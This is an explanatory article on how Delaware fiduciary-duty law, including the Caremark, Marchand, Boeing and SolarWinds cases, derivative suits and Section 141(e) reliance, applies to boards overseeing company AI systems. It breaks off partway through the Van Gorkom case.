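# How Boards Oversee AI Decision-Making: Fiduciary Duty, Governance Committees and Executive Pay

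## What do directors owe a company when an AI system makes or shapes its decisions?

Shareholders elect a board of directors to take charge of a company. In the United States, the state where a company is incorporated sets its directors' duties, and most large companies have chosen Delaware. Directors there owe the company and its shareholders a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act carefully and loyally for them. Judges developed that duty when people made every business decision, but companies now also use AI systems to grant loans, screen job applicants, settle insurance claims and sort compliance alerts. The law firm Akin Gump argued in *Does AI Care About Caremark?* (2026) that no settled code of directors' duties covers such decisions, so boards must fall back on the general principles of corporate governance.

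### Who decides what

Shareholders elect the directors, and the holders of a majority of the shares can usually remove one without giving a reason, but shareholders do not run the business. Section 141(a) of Delaware's *General Corporation Law* gives that power to the board, which may manage the company itself or have others manage it "under the direction of" the board. In large companies, the chief executive and the other officers run the business day to day, and the board supervises them.

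A board can also hand part of its power to committees of its own members. All the large companies in the S&P 500 share index have an audit committee for financial reporting, a compensation committee for executive pay and a governance committee for the board's own workings, according to Spencer Stuart's *2025 US Board Index* (2025). The average board has 10.7 directors, 86% of them independent under stock exchange rules, and meets 7.1 times a year. Governance committees meet 4.7 times a year.

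Directors' schedules do not let them make many decisions themselves, and the law does not expect them to. The modern duty of oversight comes from *In re Caremark Intern, Inc. Derivative Litigation*, a 1996 judgment of the Delaware Court of Chancery. The court gave a short list of what a board must authorise: mergers, changes in capital structure, fundamental changes in the business, the appointment and pay of the chief executive, and matters of similar weight. Officers and employees make nearly all the other decisions, some of which can do enormous damage. The court's examples included Kidder, Peabody, a securities firm that replaced its senior management after one highly paid trader's phantom trades led to large losses.

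The court assumed that a company acts "through its human agents". That is no longer quite true below board level, but it still holds for the board and its committees. The Delaware Code requires every director to be a "natural person" and every committee member to be a director, so an AI system cannot serve on either. Human directors therefore remain answerable for supervising the company, however much of it is automated.

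### Care, loyalty and the business judgment rule

The duty of care concerns how directors reach a decision. Before deciding, they must learn the material facts and read critically what management gives them. Courts look at how much time the directors had, what they read and whether they took expert advice, according to *The Delaware Way*, the state's guide to its corporate law. A court will normally find a breach only for gross negligence, a drastic departure from what a careful director would do. Directors need not be engineers. The Caremark court quoted Judge Learned Hand's remark that directors "are not specialists like lawyers or doctors", and that the law requires them to apply faithfully the ability they have.

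The duty of loyalty concerns whose interests the directors serve. A clear example of disloyalty is self-dealing, as when a director steers the company into buying software from a firm she owns. But a director with nothing to gain can also be disloyal by failing to act in good faith. Directors who knowingly let the company break the law for profit are disloyal, even if all the profit goes to the shareholders. A failure to oversee the company is also disloyal if it is serious enough to amount to bad faith.

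The business judgment rule limits how far courts will go in enforcing these duties. If most of the directors have no conflicting interest, and they decide with due care and in good faith, a court will let the decision stand even if it turns out badly. The Caremark court said that even a decision a judge considers "stupid" or "egregious" is no ground for liability, so long as the directors followed a rational process or made a good-faith effort to serve the company. It reasoned that judges and juries are poorly equipped to second-guess business decisions, and that investors would lose in the long run if they tried.

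An AI system can cause a company the same loss whether its directors were careful, grossly negligent or disloyal. Suppose a lender's board approves an AI system that sets credit limits, after reading the test results and questioning the people who ran the tests, and the system then loses a lot of money. The business judgment rule protects the directors. If they had approved the system in five minutes without asking whether anyone had tested it, they might well have been grossly negligent. If they had learned that it was breaking lending law and left it running because it made money, they would have been disloyal.

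### Why carelessness rarely costs directors money

Section 102(b)(7) of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter I. Formation* allows a company to put a clause in its charter, the founding document, that excuses directors from paying damages for carelessness. The clause cannot excuse disloyalty, acts not in good faith, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of the law or a transaction from which the director gained an improper personal benefit.

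The clause protects directors who make honest mistakes but not those who are disloyal because of its purpose, which *The Delaware Way* describes as encouraging creative management and good-faith risk-taking. A director who could lose her savings over one honest mistake would vote against risky projects that the shareholders want the company to try. Protecting disloyal directors would not serve that purpose, since shareholders gain nothing from directors who feel free to cheat them or ignore the job.

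Officers get less protection than directors. A company's charter may also excuse some officers from damages for carelessness, but not in a suit brought by the company or on its behalf. So a chief executive who deploys an untested claims system could owe the company damages for gross negligence, while the directors who approved it with little scrutiny owe nothing.

In the lender example, the board that voted in five minutes will probably owe no damages if the charter has the usual clause, but the board that tolerated the lawbreaking faces a serious risk of liability. Shareholders' lawyers gain little by alleging only that directors were careless about AI. They need facts suggesting that the directors knew of a serious problem and did nothing, or never tried to find out whether one existed, which are the failures that Caremark claims cover.

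### How a shareholder sues on the company's behalf

When directors harm a company, the claim for compensation belongs to the company, and the board controls the company's lawsuits, so the directors would have to decide to sue themselves. Courts invented the derivative suit because directors might not hold themselves to account, as the Court of Chancery explained in *Agostino v. Hicks* (2004), reprinted in Open Casebook's *Stockholder Litigation*. In a derivative suit, a shareholder brings the company's claim, and any damages go to the company. Business Law Today's *The Demand Review Committee* describes this as two suits in one, first a suit to make the company sue and then the company's own suit against the people who harmed it.

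The first of these is a serious obstacle. The shareholder must either ask the board to bring the claim, a step called making a demand, or show that asking would be futile. Some states require a demand every time, as Troutman Pepper (2021) point out. Delaware excuses it, but not lightly. Under the test that the state's highest court adopted in the Delaware Supreme Court's *United Food and Commercial Workers Union v. Zuckerberg* (2021), a judge asks of each director in turn:

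- whether she received a material personal benefit from the alleged misconduct;
- whether she faces a substantial likelihood of liability on the claims;
- whether she lacks independence from someone who received such a benefit or faces such liability.

If the answer to any of these questions is yes for at least half of the board, the shareholder may go ahead without asking the board. Half is enough because a board normally acts by majority vote, and an evenly split board cannot authorise a lawsuit.

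The case shows how hard this is to satisfy. In 2016 Facebook's board approved a change to its shares that would have let Mark Zuckerberg sell most of his stock and keep control. Shareholders sued, and Facebook dropped the plan shortly before trial. It had spent more than $20 million on its defence, and it then paid the shareholders' lawyers more than $68 million under a doctrine that rewards lawyers whose suit has benefited the company. A union pension fund brought a derivative suit to recover the money. By then the board had nine members. Facebook did not argue that three of them, including Zuckerberg, could judge a demand impartially, and the fund conceded that two others could. The fund therefore had to show that at least two of the remaining four could not.

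None of the four had gained personally from the plan. Facebook's charter protected directors from liability for carelessness, and the fund conceded that it had not alleged anything worse against them. The case therefore depended on whether they were independent of Zuckerberg. The fund argued, among other things, that Reed Hastings was not independent because Netflix, which he had co-founded, bought advertising from Facebook. The court found that the complaint did not show these purchases were material to Netflix. It found the allegations against two of the others equally weak, and the suit failed.

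For AI, the most important of these questions is whether directors are likely to be liable, because it ties the demand requirement to the charter clause. When directors could owe damages for carelessness, a well-supported claim of it let a shareholder bypass the board and sue. Under the clause, it no longer does. A derivative suit against directors over a careless AI rollout therefore fails both because they owe no damages and because the shareholder cannot bypass the board. The clause also helps a careless chief executive, although it protects her less, because directors who face no liability and are not beholden to her decide whether the company sues.

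### Systems that advise, systems that need approval and systems that decide alone

An AI-assisted decision can leave people a great deal of room or almost none.

At one end, the system only advises. The law firm Akin Gump describes a case in which staff at a mid-sized public company used an AI tool to draft the chief executive's answers for a quarterly investor call. Nobody checked the drafts thoroughly. One misstated the company's compliance with federal disclosure rules, and an inquiry and a dip in the share price followed. The firm does not name the company, and the story may be a composite. This kind of case is fairly easy to handle legally, because a person chose to use the words and can be held responsible for them.

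Further along, the system decides subject to human approval. For example, an insurer's system might mark a claim for denial, and an examiner must sign before the letter goes out. The California privacy regulator's rules on automated decisions include a usable test of whether such approval is meaningful. Under the wording quoted in Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology*, the reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. An examiner who signs four hundred denials a day without opening the files would fail that test, and the system would in effect be deciding alone. The California rule concerns personal data and does not define what directors owe in Delaware, but a director who hears that "a human approves every decision" might reasonably ask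 how long each approval takes and how often reviewers overrule the system.

In the most automated cases, no one approves individual decisions. Upstart, an American lending platform, reports that more than 90% of its loans are fully automated, "with no human intervention by Upstart", though this does not rule out intervention by the lenders on its platform. People still choose the model, the data and the cut-offs used to decide who gets a loan.

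The most obvious change for a board is scale. A system that handles 1,000 applications a day makes about 51,000 decisions between meetings of an average S&P 500 board. A loan officer with poor judgment affects only the applications she handles, but a flaw in the system can affect all 51,000 before the directors meet again.

Decisions are also harder for directors to see when a system makes them automatically. An executive looks at a draft answer before using it, but automated refusals reach directors as totals, complaints or a letter from a regulator. How much directors can learn about them therefore depends on what someone decided in advance to count.

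AI can also make it harder for a board to find out why a decision was made. A board can ask the chief executive why she gave investors a particular answer. It can also ask a claims examiner about a decision, though she may only be able to point to what the system recommended. When the system decides alone, the board can only question the people who bought or built it, tested it and set its limits. They can explain why they trusted it in general but may not know why it turned down a particular applicant. A company can keep a decision record, and some systems can generate a reason on request, but it is hard to tell whether either reflects what actually drove the result.

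Directors owe the same duties whether an AI system shapes a decision or makes it alone. When the system decides alone, though, the decision that matters is the choice to deploy it, which replaces thousands or millions of smaller choices that people used to make one at a time. That choice is arguably the most consequential business judgment in the chain, but the Caremark court's list of things a board must authorise does not include it unless it amounts to a fundamental change in the business. Officers will usually make it, and the directors' role is then mostly oversight.

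### Using AI, building AI and bringing it into the boardroom

Discussions of "AI and the board" often combine two jobs that have little in common, overseeing a company's use of AI and overseeing the development of AI. The loans and claims above involve the first job, which now concerns boards in most industries. The second falls mainly to the boards of the laboratories that train and release models. For those boards, the problem of scale is nearly reversed. Releases are few and large, so directors could in principle examine each one and question the people responsible at length, but a mistake may harm people who never dealt with the company.

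*AI in the Boardroom*, by Bafus, Bell and Grasso, treats directors' own use of AI separately from their oversight of company systems. It associates different risks with that use: leaks of confidential papers, loss of legal privilege, and stored data that an opponent in a lawsuit could obtain. Directors' use of AI also bears on the duty of care, since a director who reads only an AI summary of the board papers may not be adequately informed.

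Corporate Board Member's *As Board AI Use Rises, Rules And Oversight Remain Scarce* reports a survey of 104 directors of US public companies, 82% of whom had used generative AI for board work in the previous six months, up from 66% in September 2025. Roughly 30% had used it to summarise board books or other meeting materials. Only 6% reported a formal policy specific to the board, and 54% said their company gave directors no guidance at all. *How boards are using AI today* (Cooper and Morrison, 2026) found that most respondents were unsure whether their directors used such tools, which suggests that companies often do not know. In Deloitte's detailed results from the same survey, 51% had no board-specific policy or guidance, close to the 54% in the survey of directors. Both surveys are small, and they measure only AI use in the boardroom. A board with strict rules for its own use of chatbots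 may still never have asked how the company's claims system decides whom to pay.

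## When does a failure to oversee AI become a breach of duty?

Officers usually decide whether to deploy an AI system, so directors mostly answer for how they supervised it. Poor supervision alone will rarely cost directors money, because under the usual charter clause a shareholder seeking damages must show disloyalty. In an oversight case, that means showing that the directors acted in bad faith by knowingly failing to do their job. Delaware judges worked out which facts support a conclusion of bad faith in cases about ice cream, aircraft and hacked software, and lawyers now apply those cases to AI by analogy.

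### No reporting system, or a warning ignored

The Caremark judgment of 1996 established that directors must make a good-faith effort to have a system that brings serious risks to their attention. Ten years later, in *Stone v. Ritter*, the Delaware Supreme Court endorsed this duty of oversight and set out two ways to breach it. *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, a 2021 Delaware Court of Chancery opinion by Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn, quotes the test. Directors breach the duty if they "utterly failed to implement any reporting or information system or controls", or if they have such a system but "consciously failed to monitor or oversee its operations".

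Claims that a board neglected a working reporting system usually depend on a red flag, a warning that reaches directors and clearly signals illegality or serious harm to the company. Suppose an insurer uses AI to settle policyholders' claims. If the board never tries to arrange reports on how the AI treats policyholders, it has no reporting system for that risk. If it does get reports, and one shows the AI refusing claims that state law requires the insurer to pay, that report is a red flag, and doing nothing about it could be disloyal.

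In both situations the shareholder must also show that the directors acted in bad faith. The Delaware Court of Chancery's *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle* (2022), a judgment about the hacking of the software company SolarWinds, lists three forms of bad faith recognised in Delaware. A director may intentionally pursue some purpose other than the company's interests, intend to break the law, or deliberately fail to act when she knows she has a duty to. Oversight cases nearly always concern the third form. A board that tried to oversee a system but did it badly has therefore not been disloyal. As the judge wrote, "Carelessness absent scienter is not bad faith," where scienter is the legal term for guilty knowledge.

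Direct evidence that directors knowingly ignored their duties is rare, so judges have to infer it from what the board did and did not do. They usually decide whether to draw that inference before any trial. Because of the demand requirement, the shareholder must set out particular facts in the complaint, often taken from company documents obtained through a books-and-records request. The judge assumes those facts are true and decides whether the case may go ahead. The rulings that follow were all made at this stage, and none is a finding that a director did anything wrong. Few complaints survive it. The Caremark court described oversight liability as "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff, and later judges have often repeated the remark.

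### When the risk is central to the business

For more than a decade after Stone, most well-known oversight cases were about financial wrongdoing such as accounting fraud. The Delaware Supreme Court's *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) instead concerned a listeria outbreak at Blue Bell Creameries, one of the largest American ice cream makers. In early 2015, the outbreak forced the company to recall all its products, close all its plants and lay off over a third of its workers. According to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Dismissal of Bad Faith Claim Against Directors* (2019), the contamination was linked to three deaths. The Supreme Court revived a shareholder's suit against the directors that a lower court had dismissed.

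Blue Bell sold little besides ice cream, so the court regarded food safety as "essential and mission critical". A mission-critical risk is so central to the business that courts look for board-level oversight of it. On the facts alleged, Blue Bell's board had left food safety to management. The Delaware Court of Chancery later summarised the alleged gaps: no committee dealt with food safety, no rule required managers to report on it, the board had no schedule for considering it, and the minutes showed no regular discussion of it. Managers had received worrying reports in the period before the deaths. The minutes contained no sign that managers passed these reports to the board, though they did give it some favourable news.

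The directors pointed out that Blue Bell had complied with food regulations. The court was not persuaded, because management mostly handles inspections and permits, and their existence does not suggest that directors were monitoring anything. The court left directors wide discretion over the design of a monitoring system, but they must "try" to have one that reports to the board.

Marchand made judges more willing to infer bad faith when nobody on the board was monitoring the risk most likely to ruin the company, though it did not create a new kind of claim. The judge in the SolarWinds case read Marchand cautiously. In his view, the lack of a system for monitoring a particular risk does not prove bad faith by itself, because the lack must result from bad faith. He thought this was especially important for risks that no law addresses. A board that receives no reports on AI therefore risks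 liability, but is not automatically liable.

A board's exposure to liability depends on what the company's AI does. At a largely automated lender like Upstart, few risks, if any, are more central than a faulty lending model. A bank that relies on machine learning to detect money laundering is in a similar position, since the system largely determines whether the bank obeys the law. A tool that drafts emails is not mission-critical for most companies, and courts are unlikely to expect a board committee to oversee it.

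Giving directors only the good news may be the easiest of Blue Bell's failures for a company using AI to repeat. Managers can truthfully report that a claims system is 97% accurate on average, even when the complaints file shows that most of the errors affect one group of customers. Directors who see only the average will have no reason to worry.

### Boeing in 2021: a board without safety reports

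The first Boeing case applied Marchand to an automated system, though not to AI. As Zurn (2021) recounted, Boeing had added software to its 737 MAX that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The software relied on a single faulty sensor, and Boeing had not explained it adequately to pilots or regulators. Two aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Shareholders sued over the billions of dollars Boeing then lost.

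Boeing's board had five standing committees, and none of their charters mentioned aircraft safety. The audit committee handled risk but concentrated on financial risk. It never discussed the 737 MAX's safety between the start of the aircraft's development and its grounding. A director who retired in 2011 had said that the board "doesn't have any tools to oversee" safety. Directors heard about safety when managers chose to raise it, generally in presentations about production and revenue. Employees had no internal channel for taking safety concerns to the board.

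The board's behaviour after the first crash strengthened the inference of bad faith. Its first call about the crash was optional for directors. The board materials for December 2018 covered restoring profitability and efficiency. In February 2019 the board postponed its own investigation, despite press reports of concerns about the aircraft. Directors set aside meeting time for safety only in April 2019, after the second crash and the grounding of the fleet.

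Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn of the Delaware Court of Chancery allowed the oversight claim against Boeing's directors to proceed on both grounds. She held that the shareholders had adequately alleged that the board lacked a safety reporting system and that it ignored a red flag, the first crash. The directors had argued that they closely followed the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of the 737 MAX, and that slides shown to them described safety as an "enduring value". Zurn replied that they had followed certification because it affected the production timetable, and that slogans do not amount to oversight. A board that hears only about an AI product's launch date and regulatory approvals could end up making the same argument.

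Gaps in Boeing's files also hurt the directors. Weil's *Boeing Decision Underscores Need for Board Oversight* (2021) highlights the judge's reasoning that, if the documents Boeing produced contained nothing to clear the directors, it was reasonable to infer that no such information existed. So if a board discusses AI risk at length but leaves the discussion out of its minutes, a judge at this stage may infer that it never took place.

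The parties settled in November 2021. Boeing received $237.5 million and agreed to create a board committee for aerospace safety and a safety organisation that reports to the committee. It also agreed to have at least three directors with relevant expertise and to separate the jobs of chief executive and chair.

### Boeing in 2026: ninety-five pages of warnings

On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew off a 737 MAX 9 at 15,000 feet. The pilots landed safely, and eight people had minor injuries. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed four bolts to repair some rivets and never put the bolts back. They had not recorded the removal or arranged an inspection. Three public pension funds sued the directors and officers. Zurn (2026) dismissed the case, *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, on 13 August 2026.

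By then the board looked very different. It discussed aircraft safety at every meeting. The new Aerospace Safety Committee, made up of independent directors with engineering, aviation or safety experience, met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. It received four kinds of report:

- risk registers, which tracked measures of safety and quality problems and the efforts to fix them;
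- in-service reports on recent incidents and their causes, meant to ensure that directors heard of a serious event within 24 hours or as soon as practicable;
- updates on Boeing's safety management system, including the channel through which employees could raise concerns;
- special attention reports on particular problems, such as the amount of work that had to be done again.

The audit committee also received an annual report on compliance risks. Given all this reporting, the pension funds argued that the reports themselves were the red flags, not that Boeing lacked a reporting system. Their complaint listed these red flags over 95 pages.

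Zurn thought this approach would turn thorough reporting "from a best practice into evidence of disloyalty". A board would be safer if it asked for less. To guard against that, she applied a demanding definition of a red flag, which Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) condenses into conditions that a report must meet:

- it actually reached the directors;
- it pointed to illegality or approaching serious harm so clearly that they obviously needed to act;
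- they consciously ignored it;
- it was closely connected to the harm that followed.

Most of the reports did not meet at least one of these conditions. Some described ordinary business difficulties, such as an inexperienced post-pandemic workforce and a strained supply chain. Others revealed real problems, including debris left in aircraft, poor control of tools and retaliation against employees, but the funds could not connect these to the missing bolts. The funds also argued that Boeing's production targets were too high to meet safely, but they did not allege that the targets broke any law, and the record showed that managers postponed them when problems arose.

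Two parts of the ruling are more generous to directors. One concerns employees who wrongly certified, or "stamped", manufacturing steps as complete. The board's committees had heard about this repeatedly, and in 2023 they learned that the level of mis-stamping had been steady since 2021 and that the remedies had "not yet show[n] meaningful improvement". Zurn saw this as a continuing risk that managers were working on, not a red flag that required the board to step in, and she called such reports "yellow flags". Reports that an AI system's error rate had stayed flat for three years while engineers kept retraining it would probably be yellow flags too.

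The other concerns records of removed parts, the kind of record that was missing in the door-plug case. The board had received annual compliance reports of FAA investigations and formal action against Boeing. The funds could not show that the reports gave the exact subject, so Zurn could not infer that the directors knew the records were a problem. This means that the vaguer a summary is, the harder it is to prove that directors understood it. The test in Stone offers some protection against abuse, because it covers directors who consciously disable themselves "from being informed of risks or problems". A board that deliberately kept its reports vague would invite that accusation, but it would be difficult to prove that the vagueness was deliberate.

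Law firms that advise companies welcomed the decision. Wachtell Lipton (2026) called a good-faith, well-documented oversight effort a "bulwark" against liability. The decision fits a wider pattern. According to Debevoise, several oversight claims survived in the two years after Marchand, but since 2023 the Court of Chancery has dismissed claims against the directors of several companies and let others proceed only when shareholders had detailed evidence of ignored red flags.

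### What officers owe

Officers, such as the head of claims or the chief compliance officer, are usually the most likely to notice that an AI system is failing. In the McDonald's case of 2023, the Court of Chancery extended the duty of oversight to officers within their own areas, as the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* notes. A chief compliance officer who learns that the monitoring software has stopped detecting suspicious payments and tells nobody could therefore breach the duty, even if the board knows nothing.

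Shareholders still find it hard to enforce this duty against officers because the claim belongs to the company. In the 2021 Boeing case, the claims against the directors survived, but those against the officers did not, because the shareholders had not shown that the board was unable to pursue its own executives. In 2026, the claims against the officers failed along with those against the directors. In practice, an officer who fails to oversee an AI system is mainly at risk if the board itself decides to hold her to account.

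### Breaking the law and misjudging a risk

Food and drug companies, like Boeing, make heavily regulated products. Many uses of AI are not heavily regulated, which affects how far the oversight cases apply to them. The best guide for these uses is the SolarWinds case, in which the directors won even though they had done rather little oversight.

SolarWinds sells software that companies and government agencies use to manage their computer networks. According to the complaint, Russian hackers hid malicious code in its software updates, in a breach discovered in December 2020. The breach affected up to 18,000 customers, and the share price fell by almost 40%. The full board had not discussed cybersecurity in the 26 months since the company went public. Two committees were responsible for it. One heard a briefing in February 2019 but never held the further discussion it had planned. The company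 had also been using the password "solarwinds123", which the judge called "farcical".

The SolarWinds board's record looks little better than Boeing's before the first crash. The Delaware Court of Chancery accepted that cybersecurity is mission-critical for an online software provider, but it dismissed the case for three reasons that together distinguish it from Boeing. The board had given responsibility to two genuine committees, one of which had demonstrably considered the subject, and that was enough for a minimal reporting system. Nobody had told the directors about the password or any other specific threat. The plaintiffs also did not credibly allege that the company had broken the law. Federal guidance from 2018 covered what companies should disclose about cybersecurity, not how they should protect themselves, and the stock exchange's guide was not binding.

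The judge left open whether directors could be liable for failing to monitor a business risk when no law had been broken. No Delaware court had held directors liable on that basis alone, though he could imagine "an extreme hypothetical" in which a court might. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the dismissal in 2023. In the second Boeing case, Zurn relied on the same distinction between business risk and lawbreaking.

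Judges are poorly placed to second-guess a business gamble that went wrong, which is the reason for the business judgment rule and for treating business risks differently from legal violations. They can more easily decide whether directors knew that the company was breaking the law. Directors also have no discretion to let the company break the law. *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* (Larkin, Bookout and Bannon, 2026) contrasts the informed judgments that directors may make about business risks with the black-and-white legal obligations that they must obey.

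An AI system can be subject to existing law even if no AI statute covers it. Lenders and employers must obey anti-discrimination laws whether a person or a model makes the decision. If directors learn that a hiring system is unlawfully rejecting older applicants, they have a warning of illegality like any other. But if a forecasting system orders too much stock, or a customer-service chatbot drives customers away, the loss is a business loss, and a shareholder would have great difficulty suing over the board's failure to notice. The same is probably true if a board ignores a voluntary AI standard, which resembles the guidance in the SolarWinds case. If a legislature turns that standard into law, ignoring it becomes riskier for directors, even if the AI system stays the same.

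Directors may find one defense weaker in AI cases than in cybersecurity cases. The SolarWinds judge doubted that an attack by outside criminals was connected closely enough to the board to hold directors liable, since the company was the victim. A company that uses an AI system to refuse claims cannot easily argue that it is the victim of those refusals. It would have a better argument if an outsider had tampered with the system.

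### Matera's argument: the standard stays, the proof changes

In a 2026 post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Pierluigi Matera, who teaches corporate law at Boston University, makes the most developed case that existing doctrine can cope with AI. He argues that AI does not change the legal standard, only how directors prove, or fail to prove, their good faith. He says courts will still ask whether directors consciously neglected their duty, without judging the quality of the algorithm or expecting directors to understand how it works.

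Matera focuses mainly on companies that use AI for monitoring. These systems screen transactions for fraud, look for security breaches and sort internal complaints, so they affect which problems directors hear about. When a model fails to flag a suspicious payment, there may be no alert or report, and the board papers may not mention it.

This is difficult for the traditional approach because directors cannot consciously ignore a warning that never appeared. Matera does not think they should be liable in that situation, since liability for merely missing a problem would amount to liability for negligence. He proposes looking instead for signs that the monitoring system itself is failing. One is model drift, a decline in accuracy as real conditions move away from the data used to train the model. Another is a mismatch between what the system reports and what regulators, whistleblowers or investigators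 are finding. He also points out that a fall in alerts can be as worrying as a rise. If a bank's payments double and its money-laundering alerts fall by half, laundering may have declined, but it is more likely that the system is missing suspicious payments.

In Matera's view, directors who receive such signs and keep trusting the system may be consciously disregarding their duty. This is a sensible extension of the cases, but the second Boeing ruling shows how hard such a claim would be to win. A falling alert rate has innocent explanations, so on its own it is probably a yellow flag. If managers tell the board that they are investigating, the situation resembles the stamping problem, for which Boeing's directors were not held liable. The connection between the warning and the harm would also matter, so evidence that a bank's system was missing money laundering would not help shareholders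 whose losses came from a privacy breach.

The case against the directors would be much stronger if a regulator wrote that the bank had failed to report a category of suspicious payments, the letter reached the board, and an internal test confirmed that the system could not detect them, but the directors left it unchanged because an upgrade would be expensive. They would then know about a continuing breach of the law and its cause, and existing doctrine would be enough to establish bad faith.

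### Does AI make directors more exposed?

The law firm MoFo gives AI greater prominence as a source of risk, putting AI oversight first in *Red Flags Everywhere!*, its series on ten risks for directors. It tells boards to expect the same tests as in Caremark and Boeing, and does not claim that courts have raised the standard. But it warns that general risk oversight and occasional updates from management may not be enough where an AI use is mission-critical. Its disagreement with Matera is therefore smaller than it first appears, because shareholders could plausibly allege a breach by more boards even if the standard for liability stays the same.

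One reason to expect this is that as companies hand central functions to AI, more of them take on a mission-critical risk that their committees were not designed to watch. Blue Bell was in that position with food safety. Another reason is that an AI system can break the same rule on every file, which is harder to dismiss as an isolated lapse once someone reports it to the board.

AI systems can also produce far more detailed records than people do, and Matera accepts that courts may use them to judge whether directors were paying attention. The second Boeing decision makes it less likely that every logged error will become an exhibit in a lawsuit. The pension funds could quote from three years of candid reports, but the quantity didn't help them because the court asked whether any single report made it clear to directors that they had to act.

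The filtering that worries Matera may reduce directors' risk of liability. A board that sincerely relies on a monitoring system, and hears nothing because the system cannot detect a certain kind of misconduct, has no guilty knowledge. Its shareholders may lose heavily and recover nothing. This arguably leaves a gap in the law, though Delaware has long accepted the same gap for human failures.

The risk of liability probably rises most for boards that do almost nothing to oversee an AI system that the business depends on and the law regulates. A board that has an active committee, receives regular reports and routinely follows up faces much less risk, even if the system fails badly.

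### The lawsuits so far

No Delaware court had ruled on an AI oversight claim by May 2026, and none of the many oversight decisions that Zurn cites in August is about an AI system. But shareholders have begun to bring derivative suits connected with AI. One filed in December 2025 concerns DoubleVerify, which measures online advertising, and one filed in August 2026 concerns Apple. Both complaints contain only allegations.

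The most ambitious is *Rosen v. Pichai*, which Alphabet shareholder Phil Rosen filed on 11 November 2026 in the federal court for the Northern District of California. *Alphabet investor sues Pichai and 12 others over Google's AI training data* (Rijo, 2026) describes a 74-page complaint that accuses ten directors and three other executives of letting Google train its AI on pirated books, copied images and music, and recordings of people's voices, while assuring investors that the company practised "responsible AI". Rosen claims that the defendants breached their fiduciary duties, gained unjustly at Alphabet's expense and broke federal rules on proxy statements, the documents shareholders receive before they vote.

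Rosen's theory of harm covers Alphabet's share buybacks as well as what the company might have to pay authors and artists. Alphabet spent $169.6 billion buying back shares between April 2023 and November 2025. Rosen argues that if investors did not know about the legal risk in its AI models, the share price was too high and the company overpaid. Rosen wants damages for Alphabet, the return of executive pay and a court order changing how the board oversees compliance with copyright and biometric privacy law.

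As of 29 November, Alphabet had not responded and no court had tested any of the allegations. If Delaware's standards apply, the fiduciary claim faces several obstacles. In Rijo's summary, the leaders are accused of having "knew, or should have known" how Google trained its models, but directors who merely should have known were careless, not disloyal. The complaint also alleges that they adopted "an unlawful business strategy", which is closer to knowingly breaking the law for profit than to poor monitoring. That would be the most serious kind of disloyalty, but Rosen would need facts showing that the directors understood the strategy to be illegal. Its legality is also disputed in separate suits by authors, artists, musicians and voice professionals.

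The choice of court could also matter. Before suing in Delaware, the Boeing pension funds sued in a federal court in Virginia, which let their securities claims continue but dismissed the oversight claims because it considered Delaware a more appropriate place for them. If the California court takes the same view, Rosen may have to bring his oversight claim before the Delaware judges who decided the Boeing and SolarWinds cases.

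## May directors rely on what an AI system tells them?

Directors of large companies approve mergers and budgets based on papers that other people wrote, and a Delaware statute protects them when they rely on those papers reasonably. AI systems now write or summarise some of these papers. The statute was written on the assumption that a person is responsible for each paper, so it is unclear how far it protects directors who rely on an AI system's work.

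### Whom Section 141(e) lets directors trust

Section 141(e) of the Delaware Code makes a director "fully protected in relying in good faith" on the company's records, and on information, opinions, reports or statements that its officers, employees or board committees present. It also protects good-faith reliance on "any other person", such as an investment bank or an engineering firm, if the director reasonably believes that the matter falls within that person's "professional or expert competence" and the company chose the adviser "with reasonable care".

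Section 141(e)'s protection covers directors but not officers, so a chief executive who trusts a faulty AI system cannot invoke it. The Delaware Court of Chancery has also confined full protection to directors with no personal interest in the decision, and to claims that they breached their duty of care, a limit that *Reinterpreting Section 141(e) of Delaware's General Corporation Law* criticises. Because the usual charter clause already spares directors from paying damages for carelessness, Section 141(e) probably matters most at companies without that clause. At other companies, its conditions are still a useful description of responsible reliance.

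### Can software be an expert?

The difficulty is the word "person". Section 141 reserves board seats for a "natural person" but uses plain "person" for outside advisers, which can include an accounting firm. An AI system is not a legal person of any kind, so it cannot sign a contract or be sued. On a plain reading, a director who relies on a chatbot's valuation is not relying on anyone the statute mentions.

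*Governing the Board's Own Use of AI* (2026), by the law firm Goodwin, reaches a similar result based on the purpose of the protection. It argues that reliance assumes that someone accountable stands behind the source. Directors can vet and question officers and experts, who have their own duties and reputations at stake. Company records are reliable because the company creates them under internal controls. Raw AI output has neither kind of backing, so Goodwin would not treat it as expert advice or, ordinarily, as a company record. Goodwin cites no Delaware ruling on the point.

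AI output can still reach directors in a form the statute covers. If the finance chief builds a forecast with an AI tool, checks it and presents it as her own, the directors are relying on an officer's report. If a valuation firm uses AI, they are relying on the firm, though choosing it "with reasonable care" arguably now includes asking how it checks its models. Records are harder to classify. A lender's log of approved loans, kept under the company's own controls, looks much like a company record even if software wrote every line, but a paragraph a chatbot produced for one director before a meeting does not.

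### Van Gorkom and the questions nobody asked

The classic example of an uninformed board decision is the one the Delaware Supreme Court reviewed in *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985). Jerome Van Gorkom ran Trans Union, a company that leased railway cars. In September 1980 he offered to sell it to the investor Jay Pritzker for $55 a share, when the shares were trading at about $38. He had chosen the price himself and then asked the company's controller whether a buyer who borrowed most of the money could repay the loans within five years. That calculation could show whether a buyer could afford $55 a share, but not whether the company was worth more.

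Van Gorkom called a board meeting for the next day, a Saturday, without telling most of the directors what it was about. He spoke for twenty minutes. The merger agreement arrived too late for the directors to study, and Van Gorkom had not read it either. After about two hours the directors approved the sale, and he signed the agreement that evening.

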